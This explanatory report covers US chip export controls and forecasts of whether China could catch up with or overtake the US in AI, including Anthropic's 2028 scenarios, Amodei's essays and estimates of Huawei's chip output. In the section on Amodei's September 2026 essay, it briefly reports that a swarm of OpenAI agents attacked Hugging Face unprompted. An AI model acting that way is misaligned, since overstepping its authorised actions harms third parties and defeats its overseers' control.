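# Forecasts that China could overtake the United States in AI without chip controls: how they are made and how they have held up

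## What are chip controls, and what does it mean for a country to lead in AI?

Chip controls are United States export rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The US Commerce Department issued the first set covering all of China in October 2022 and has changed the rules every year since, mostly to tighten them but sometimes to loosen them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), the controls are meant to preserve the American lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. AI companies and policy institutes publish forecasts of how the two countries would compare in AI if the controls were weak or absent. In the best-known forecast, published in May 2026, the American AI company Anthropic wrote that China could catch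 up by 2028.

### Why AI depends on advanced chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than one that performs them one at a time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first built to draw video-game images, work this way, and data centres now use versions designed for AI. A chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory quickly, so AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor. In a large job, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so the links between them must also be fast. US rules have at different times limited arithmetic speed, memory and links.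 "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power that this hardware supplies.

Very few companies can produce such chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the leading ones, and AMD, also American, is a smaller rival. TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures Nvidia's designs. TSMC relies on specialised machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and the US government has negotiated with the Japanese and Dutch governments to align their export rules for these machines with its own. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and SMIC is the leading manufacturer. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls can also cover chips made in foreign plants that use US technology, software or equipment.

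Companies use these chips to train AI models and to run them. In training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, measures its errors and adjusts its parameters to reduce them. This process repeats, often for months, on a single cluster of chips. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, means computing answers for users. The main training run happens once per model, but every request requires more computation, so the computing power needed for inference grows with the number of users. A country short of chips might therefore train a strong model and still be unable to offer it to many people. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the first round of controls as covering the logic chips that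 AI developers need both to train models and to run them.

### The controls since 2022

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted named companies, especially Huawei, by placing them on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires their suppliers to get a licence. The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. They restricted chipmaking equipment and, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* recounts, stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips there. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* later described two weaknesses in the rules. Officials had underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. They had also relied heavily on the speed of the links between chips, a specification that manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after sale. Nvidia soon had chips for the Chinese market that fell just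 below the limits.

The October 2023 revision closed that gap by basing the controls on a chip's "total processing performance" and on how much of that performance it delivers for its area. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and added 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to the Entity List.

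In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to stop China from obtaining American compute through other countries. Under the rule, the United States and 18 partners could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import, and China and other adversaries would almost certainly be refused. The rule also placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

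The United States then loosened its policy on sales to China itself. In April 2025 the Commerce Department blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had modified for China, but President Trump later overturned the decision. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, formally changed the policy on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default. They now judge each application on its merits, provided the chip scores below 21,000 on total processing performance and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must certify that American customers will face no delay and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it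 has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026), and the first H200s arrived only around August. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Beijing has also limited deliveries by restricting H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong awaiting its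 approval. An American licence therefore does not guarantee that a chip reaches a Chinese data centre, and any forecast about a world without controls has to assume something about what Beijing would let in.

### Renting chips abroad, and other gaps

For most of this period a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could legally rent one. The Commerce Department held in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese firms reportedly rented Blackwell chips in Southeast Asian data centres run by Megaspeed and other companies.

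A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes its terms. A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, equal to about 570 of the most powerful chips the January rule allows. Large training runs use many times that number. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also now need a licence, because buyers there might pass them on. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence,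 so it is too early to see the rule's effects.

Some gaps remain. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, so a Chinese firm could perhaps still rent smaller amounts at unconnected sites, which would suit running a model better than training one. Restrictions on listed Chinese companies do not automatically cover their subsidiaries, and a rule to change that is on hold until 10 January 2027 as part of a trade agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, China also still has access to some chipmaking equipment and design software, the technology for older kinds of chips, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff. Export rules also cannot stop a Chinese factory from getting more out of machines it already owns. By September 2023, for example, SMIC was making a processor for Huawei's phones that was well beyond what the 2022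 rules were meant to allow.

### The frontier, open-weight models and distillation

"Frontier" models are the most capable models at a given date. As better models come out, one that was at the frontier in 2024 may be far behind it in 2026. Forecasters therefore usually express a country's position as a lag, the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching the same level.

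An open-weight model has parameters, also called weights, that its developer publishes, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can monitor them or cut them off. A developer can't do this to people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware, and Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that nobody can recall copies after the weights are published. American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight releases, and Chinese companies now lead them. Large open-weight models are still expensive to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each they fill 2,800 gigabytes, and an H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need about twenty H200s just to hold the model.

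Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and problems, collects the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to reproduce them. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and it skips part of the expensive work of finding out how to produce such answers. Commey lists distillation, along with theft of the weights and access bought through intermediaries, as a way for a determined actor to get around a restriction. Chip controls do little to prevent it because only text crosses the border. Distillation matters for forecasts because it can shorten a country's lag without any more chips. It is much less clear that it could put a follower ahead of the leader, since the method requires a stronger model to copy from.

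### Four meanings of "ahead"

Forecasters, officials and companies use "ahead" in at least four senses, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

Leading in AI most often means having the most capable model, as measured by some set of tests. When people say a country is a certain number of months ahead, they are using this sense. Which country leads depends on the tests and on whether you count models that companies have built but not released.

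A country's total compute is easier to add up. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, puts the combined share of the United States and China at about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. But a national total can mislead, because chips spread over dozens of companies may add up to a great deal of compute without giving any one company enough in one place for a frontier training run.

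Adoption at home means how widely a country's businesses, government and armed forces use AI. It depends on prices, having enough chips to run models, and people's willingness to change how they work. A model some months behind the best is good enough for many uses, so a country could lead in adoption without having the best models.

The last sense of leading is having the models that foreigners buy or build on. A government can damage its own country's position here. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. International access to Fable returned on 1 July.

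Two weeks later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and British and American government testers tried it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. K3 reached step 17 on average, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, against 28.5 for the leading American models. China was clearly behind on the best-model measure. But K3 beat every earlier open-weight model on a separate test of hacking skill. A foreign company that had just lost access to Fable for more than two weeks could also soon download K3 and keep it, whatever the US government decided next.

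## What have AI companies and institutes predicted?

In most published forecasts, China's position depends on something the United States does, such as selling chips, building power stations or slowing down its own AI companies. Anthropic's forecast is the most detailed, and its boldest claim is in the introduction.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper released on 14 May, describes two scenarios for 2028. The company expects transformative AI by then, meaning systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center".

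Anthropic writes that most past gains in AI performance came from using more compute, and that talent, data and clever methods are of little use to a developer without enough of it. In its view, better methods cannot make up for a shortage of chips, because finding them takes experiments that need chips. A company with more compute runs more experiments, finds more improvements and gets more out of every chip it owns. AI models now do a growing share of this research, so Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound. It cites one study's estimate that if the United States tightened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

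Anthropic puts the American lead at only "at least several months", much less than that reasoning would suggest, and calls such estimates uncertain. It attributes the small gap to Chinese developers using American chips, either smuggled in or rented through foreign data centres, and distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. As examples of chip access, Anthropic cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers, and a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The US rule of November 2026, six months after the paper, is aimed at this use of foreign data centres.

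In the first scenario, the US government closes these routes by tightening the rules on chips and chipmaking tools, funding enforcement, and helping American companies detect and stop distillation. It also promotes American AI abroad. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. Every frontier developer is American, and no Chinese model matches a major US release of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies find few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies.

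In the second scenario, which Anthropic calls "neck-and-neck", the US government leaves the gaps open or loosens the rules, and Chinese models are "only a few months behind". China still gains the advantage, partly because its businesses, government and armed forces adopt AI faster than America's and so get more from slightly weaker models. Huawei and Alibaba also build data centres across poorer countries and sell cheap AI from them. They can do this because American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, meet demand inside China, which frees China's own older chips for export.

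### Catching up or overtaking?

The same paper's introduction goes further than its second scenario. In the introduction, Chinese companies exploit the gaps in the controls by "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but in the scenario no Chinese model passes an American one. "Overtaking" seems to mean in model intelligence, since it directly follows "the frontier" and Anthropic ranks intelligence as the most important of four fronts in the competition, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. It could also refer to adoption and foreign sales, where China does better in the second scenario. The scenario is more detailed than the introduction, so the paper's actual forecast is that China comes close.

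Anthropic also predicts rather little change in its bad scenario for 2028, in which the United States is a few months ahead, compared with at least several months in May 2026. In the good scenario, the lead grows to one or two years. The paper is therefore better read as a claim about what tighter controls could gain than as a claim that China will pass the United States without them.

The second scenario also includes chip controls. Anthropic attributes it to a combination of five factors, without estimating how much each contributes: distillation, overseas compute, weak enforcement on chipmaking equipment, looser chip rules and Chinese developers' use of American models in their own research. Anthropic discusses having no controls at all only in reference to the past, writing that if the United States had never limited China's access to compute, China would have had everything it needed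 to match or surpass American AI. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement elsewhere that Chinese developers lack revenue and capital as well as chips, since permission to buy chips would not supply the money. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, likewise attributes the compute shortage at Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, to both export controls and limited capital.

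Anthropic calls both scenarios "hypothetical" and says they are meant to illustrate how policy could shape 2028. It attaches no probability to either and presents no model that converts a policy into a number of months, so readers cannot tell where "12 to 24" comes from. It also omits the possibilities that the United States tightens the rules but China stays close behind, or that the United States loosens them but pulls away anyway because its companies have more money. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note of 2 December 2026 from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares a transactional approach to China with strict enforcement and adds a middle path that Rhodium considers more likely than either.

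### Amodei's essay of January 2025

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an earlier version of the two scenarios in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The essay responded to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 at reasoning tasks, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent after the release. Many people took the release as proof that the export controls had failed, but Amodei argued that it made them more important.

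Amodei's case rests on how training costs change. Spending more on training produces a better model, and better methods steadily reduce the cost of any given level of ability, which he estimated falls to about a quarter each year. Companies put the savings into smarter models, so they spend as much as before or more. Amodei then applied this to DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1. American models of similar standing were about a year old, so a fourfold fall in cost was normal. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by an amount equivalent to about a twofold difference in training cost. Together, these two factors meant that a training cost one-eighth that of the American models would have been on trend, and he thought DeepSeek's saving was probably smaller than that. V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. For Amodei, the novelty was that a Chinese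 company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

The forecast follows from this. If companies always reinvest their savings, the most capable systems will keep getting more expensive. Amodei expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. Whether China had them would decide between two outcomes:

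- If China got millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both countries. Amodei thought China might then put more talent, money and attention into military uses and, with its industrial base, take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".
- If it did not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, with such models only in the United States and allied countries. AI that helps to build better AI might make that lead last.

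Amodei called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the big American developers had. He did not consider this a failure of the controls, because they were not designed to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. He reasoned that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden, but that it is hard to hide $10 billion and even harder to hide $100 billion.

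This forecast is more specific than the one of May 2026, which has a later date and no threshold. It sets a threshold that outsiders can at least estimate, and it describes how China would end up ahead. China would first reach parity in models and then, with more factories, make better use of them. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critical reply from a newsletter on Chinese AI, asks why the date moved from 2026–2027 to 2028 and whether actions in such a short window really decide the competition.

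Between the two documents, Anthropic's staff made the argument to Congress. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the company, testified in June 2025 that without strong controls the infrastructure for the largest training runs could shift overseas. In December Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. By July 2026 the company was putting more weight on distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic again asked for tighter export controls, saying Chinese rivals were catching up fast through unauthorised copying of its models.

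### Amodei's essay of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, that summer without anyone asking them to. He proposed that every frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democracies set joint limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

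China limits how far the second step can go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reading of the essay, explains that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI in ways that American companies are working to prevent, and that if they avoided this, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. To protect the lead, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also wanted action against smuggling and against remote access to data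 centres outside China.

A lead over China could also give American companies time to work on safety. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if researchers used it well, would greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. A lead of several months is too short for that. A slowdown among democracies alone could provide that much time only if something close to Anthropic's first and better scenario came true, in which the lead is 12 to 24 months.

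In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research institute Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that measuring the US lead in months understates it. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and as AI systems take over research and other work, more compute means more researchers, experiments and workers. The country might therefore lose little or no speed overall by slowing down. Parrack considers ways this could fail, including China pooling its chips while American companies cannot, or export controls breaking down.

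Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development, partly to keep authoritarian states from building the technology first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, responds for the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of advanced AI. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". Lifland therefore expects that safety will probably require an agreement with Beijing.

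Chip controls could make such an agreement harder to reach. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded to the September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In the same story, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's access to frontier compute.

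### Other American developers

Other American companies have warned that the US lead depends on different things. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". An accompanying letter, described in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, warned that the country risked falling behind and offered a five-point plan.

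In a March 2025 submission on the government's planned AI strategy, OpenAI told the White House that the American lead was not wide and was narrowing, and cited DeepSeek as the evidence. In a second submission that October, OpenAI said that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and urged the government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. On this account, even if the United States kept every advanced chip out of China, it could still lose ground because it lacked the electricity to run its own. OpenAI gave no date by which the lead would disappear. Anthropic also counts cheap and abundant energy among China's strengths. Spare electricity is more valuable to a country with inferior chips, because they need more power to do the same work.

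Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind, but that Chinese developers had not yet shown they could go beyond the frontier. He was assessing the present rather than making a forecast. Most of the warnings pass over his second point, though a country that relies on distillation still needs discoveries of its own to take the lead. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and xAI later backed Amodei's call to slow down, all within a day of its publication.

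### Predictions that outsiders can score

The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, ends each edition with predictions that its authors grade a year later. One prediction for the year to October 2026 was that a Chinese lab would overtake the mostly American labs at the frontier on a major leaderboard. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* counts the prediction as correct only if a Chinese model reaches first place on a widely followed ranking of general ability, such as LMArena, where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, or the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. A win on a narrow subtask doesn't qualify, and the result must survive routine updates to the ranking.

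The prediction came with no condition about chips and was based on how thin the margins already were. DeepSeek had reported that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on one mathematics test, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1, and 49.2 against 48.9 on a set of programming tasks. The reasoning was that, with differences that small, first place would depend on when each company released its models. That makes the prediction easy to check, but it could come true without China having the strongest models. A Chinese lab could hold first place for a few weeks between two American releases, while American companies had stronger models that they had not yet made public.

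David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, calculated from published product plans that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, about three months old when he wrote, still fell short of an Nvidia chip from 2022. Anyone will be able to check the projected ratio when the 2027 chips appear. But it compares single chips, so it doesn't account for how many each country has, or for the American chips China could still buy or rent.

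### Forecasts that the controls will fail or backfire

Some forecasters think the controls themselves help China. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a Brookings commentary published two days after Nvidia's shares fell, suggested that the rules "may actually be accelerating" China's progress because a shortage of chips was pushing Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. It added that broad controls cost American companies sales while doing little for American leadership.

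Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, has made this case most bluntly. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to about half. In his view, they give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and developers worldwide a reason to learn to use Huawei's chips. That November he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, citing its cheaper energy and lighter regulation. Within hours he softened this, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that the United States could still win by racing ahead and attracting developers everywhere. He gave no date for either prediction. Parekh notes that Huang also opposed the idea of slowing down, two days before Amodei's essay appeared.

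Anthropic disputes both halves of this argument. It says the controls did not create China's ambition to make its own chips, because Beijing set up its main programmes to subsidise chipmaking years earlier, and it sees little sign that Chinese chips will challenge American ones. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. On efficiency, Amodei argued in 2025 that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American rivals, so scarcity could not be the main reason for its innovations. That weakens the Brookings argument, but it also means that DeepSeek's early success is weak evidence of how Chinese developers would cope with a severe shortage.

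A different worry is that the controls could work too well. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed US companies were about to gain a lasting advantage. Pensalwar (2026) gives a milder warning in the *Fortune* article *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, which urges Congress to go beyond chip controls.

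Anthropic and Huang thus warn of similar outcomes from opposite policies. US policy in 2026 has matched neither, since the government has licensed some chip sales to China while restricting rentals abroad. If a Chinese model took the lead in 2028, Anthropic could attribute that to gaps in the controls, while Huang could still blame the controls themselves.

None of the forecasts below includes a probability, and only the two from State of AI and Feith can be checked without first determining whether a particular policy was in force.

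| Who | When made | Condition | Predicted outcome | Date | Probability | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | China gets millions of chips | Both countries have powerful AI; China may then take a wider lead | 2026–2027 | None | Partly: outsiders can estimate chip numbers, but "powerful AI" needs an agreed test |
| Amodei | January 2025 | China does not get them | Only the US and its allies have powerful AI, at least for a time | 2026–2027 | None | Partly, for the same reason |
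| Brookings | January 2025 | Controls stay in place | China's progress may speed up | None | None | Only against an estimate of progress without controls |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | US builds power stations too slowly | US loses ground to China | None | None | Capacity yes, loss of the lead no |
| State of AI | October 2025 | None | Chinese lab takes first place on a major general leaderboard | October 2026 | None | Yes |
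| Huang | November 2025 | US energy costs and regulation stay as they are | China wins the AI race | None | None | No: he did not define winning |
| Anthropic, scenario one | May 2026 | US tightens controls and curbs distillation | US models 12–24 months ahead | 2028 | None | Only if the US adopts the policies, and with an agreed measure of lag |
| Anthropic, scenario two | May 2026 | US leaves gaps open or loosens controls | Chinese models a few months behind; "overtaking" in the introduction only | 2028 | None | Only if the US does not act, and with the same measure |
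| Feith | 2026 | None stated | Nvidia's best chip up to 17 times as powerful as Huawei's | 2027 | None | Yes |
| Amodei | September 2026 | US companies slow down by more than their lead | Chinese projects could pull ahead | None | None | Only if they slow down that much |
| Parrack | October 2026 | US slows down but keeps its compute advantage | Little or no loss of speed overall | None | None | Only if the US slows down |

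## How is a national lead projected?

Forecasters project a national lead by counting each country's compute, converting the ratio into months, extending a trend in test scores, or writing a scenario based on their own judgement. Most forecasts combine several of these methods. Anthropic's, for example, uses other analysts' chip counts and two scenarios.

### Counting compute

Chinese companies use chips made in China, American chips bought under licence, smuggled chips and chips rented in foreign data centres. An analyst estimates how many come from each source, multiplies each number by the performance of that type of chip, and adds the results. The compute ratio is the American total divided by the Chinese total.

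The size of a projected lead depends heavily on what the analyst counts. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three. But 2.7 million of the Chinese chips were weakened versions that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and the rest were Huawei's, so the ratio in computing power was larger. The paper also gives a ratio of 30, based on comparing the chips of five American AI companies with the target for a Chinese state computing network. That comparison leaves out most of the chips that Chinese companies own.

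To weight chips by performance, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that could do the same arithmetic. They must choose a number format, because a chip does more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much of the AI compute made in 2026 as China if Nvidia's Blackwell chips worked with eight-bit numbers, and 49 times as much if they worked with four-bit numbers. An earlier IFP analysis, which did not separate the two formats, put the ratio at 31. When IFP wrote, there was no evidence that developers were training large models with four-bit arithmetic, so the eight-bit estimate was the better guide to training.

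IFP's ratios cover only the chips made in one year. Older chips still work, and China bought many American ones before the rules tightened, so the ratio between the two countries' total stocks is smaller. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts American compute capacity at roughly ten times China's. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent, a ratio of about five to one.

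Analysts must also decide whether to count all the chips licensed for sale to China or only those delivered. IFP (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from IAPS, another policy institute, put the limit at about 890,000 chips, enough to raise China's projected processing power for 2026 by over 250 per cent. According to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), officials approved almost that many within six months. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", and Brookings' *Ball game's over* notes that Chinese companies had not bought a single H200 by mid-May because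 Beijing objected. In May, an analyst who counted licences would therefore have projected more than three times as much compute for China in 2026 as one who counted deliveries.

Smuggling and renting leave fewer records, so estimates of them are rougher. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) suggests that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could add more than 60 per cent to China's total.

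### Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia

Anthropic supports its claim that the compute gap is widening with an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The figures come from McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis that the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire took the performance of each chip from the two companies' published product plans and multiplied it by an assumed number of chips. For Huawei there were two sets of assumptions:

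| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power, median case | under 3% | about 2% | 1% |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Anthropic presents the high case as what Huawei "will produce", but McGuire meant it as an upper bound. Its chip count for 2025 is twice the highest public estimate of Huawei's production. Anthropic therefore chose figures that are favorable to China.

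Huawei's share falls in both cases even though its chip output at least doubles each year. Nvidia releases a more powerful generation every year, and McGuire assumes that each new one makes up 20 per cent of production in its first year and 80 per cent in its second. Huawei's plan had its chips getting slightly less powerful for a time, with the Ascend 950 series, due in 2026, performing fewer calculations per second than the Ascend 910C it follows. McGuire thinks this could mean that SMIC was struggling to make the older design, and that TSMC in Taiwan had made most or all of the earlier chips.

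McGuire doesn't model Huawei's factories, so the chip counts depend on assumptions about yield, memory and tools. McGuire cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, in 2025, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory. Some of the dies were left over from nearly three million that TSMC had made for Huawei in breach of the controls. On tools, McGuire assumes that SMIC can't move beyond 7-nanometre manufacturing, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

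The comparison covers only Nvidia and Huawei. McGuire estimates that the Chinese firm Cambricon would add 12 per cent to Huawei's computing power and that Google's own chips would add 34 per cent to Nvidia's, so including both would raise the ratio of US to Chinese computing power by about a fifth. McGuire also uses advertised performance. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs only about 60 per cent as well as an H100, which suggests that the real gap is wider than the advertised figures imply.

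### Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output

In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reached almost the same share with a different method, estimating how many chips Huawei could finish from how much memory it could get. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips. Half of these, 750,000, use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make in large amounts. Another 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025. A further 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the last 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

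These chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's share is just under 4 per cent, and no more than 6 per cent within Epoch AI's range. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives a share of less than 1 per cent, but it counts only the 750,000 newest chips and compares them with the output of all Huawei's American competitors.

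Epoch AI's model shows the effects of yield, memory and tools. Yield is the share of dies that work. If flaws are spread evenly over a silicon wafer, yield falls exponentially as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. In Epoch AI's example, a factory that gets a 70 per cent yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would get 12 per cent on an AI chip of 800 square millimetres. Huawei reduced its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. With the same density of flaws, that change would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent, but make the chip less powerful.

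Memory is the tightest limit for now. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. It uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT's monthly production of wafers for high-bandwidth memory will rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and assumes that Huawei gets between 65 and 75 per cent of the output. With that supply, Huawei could make only around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could buy at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

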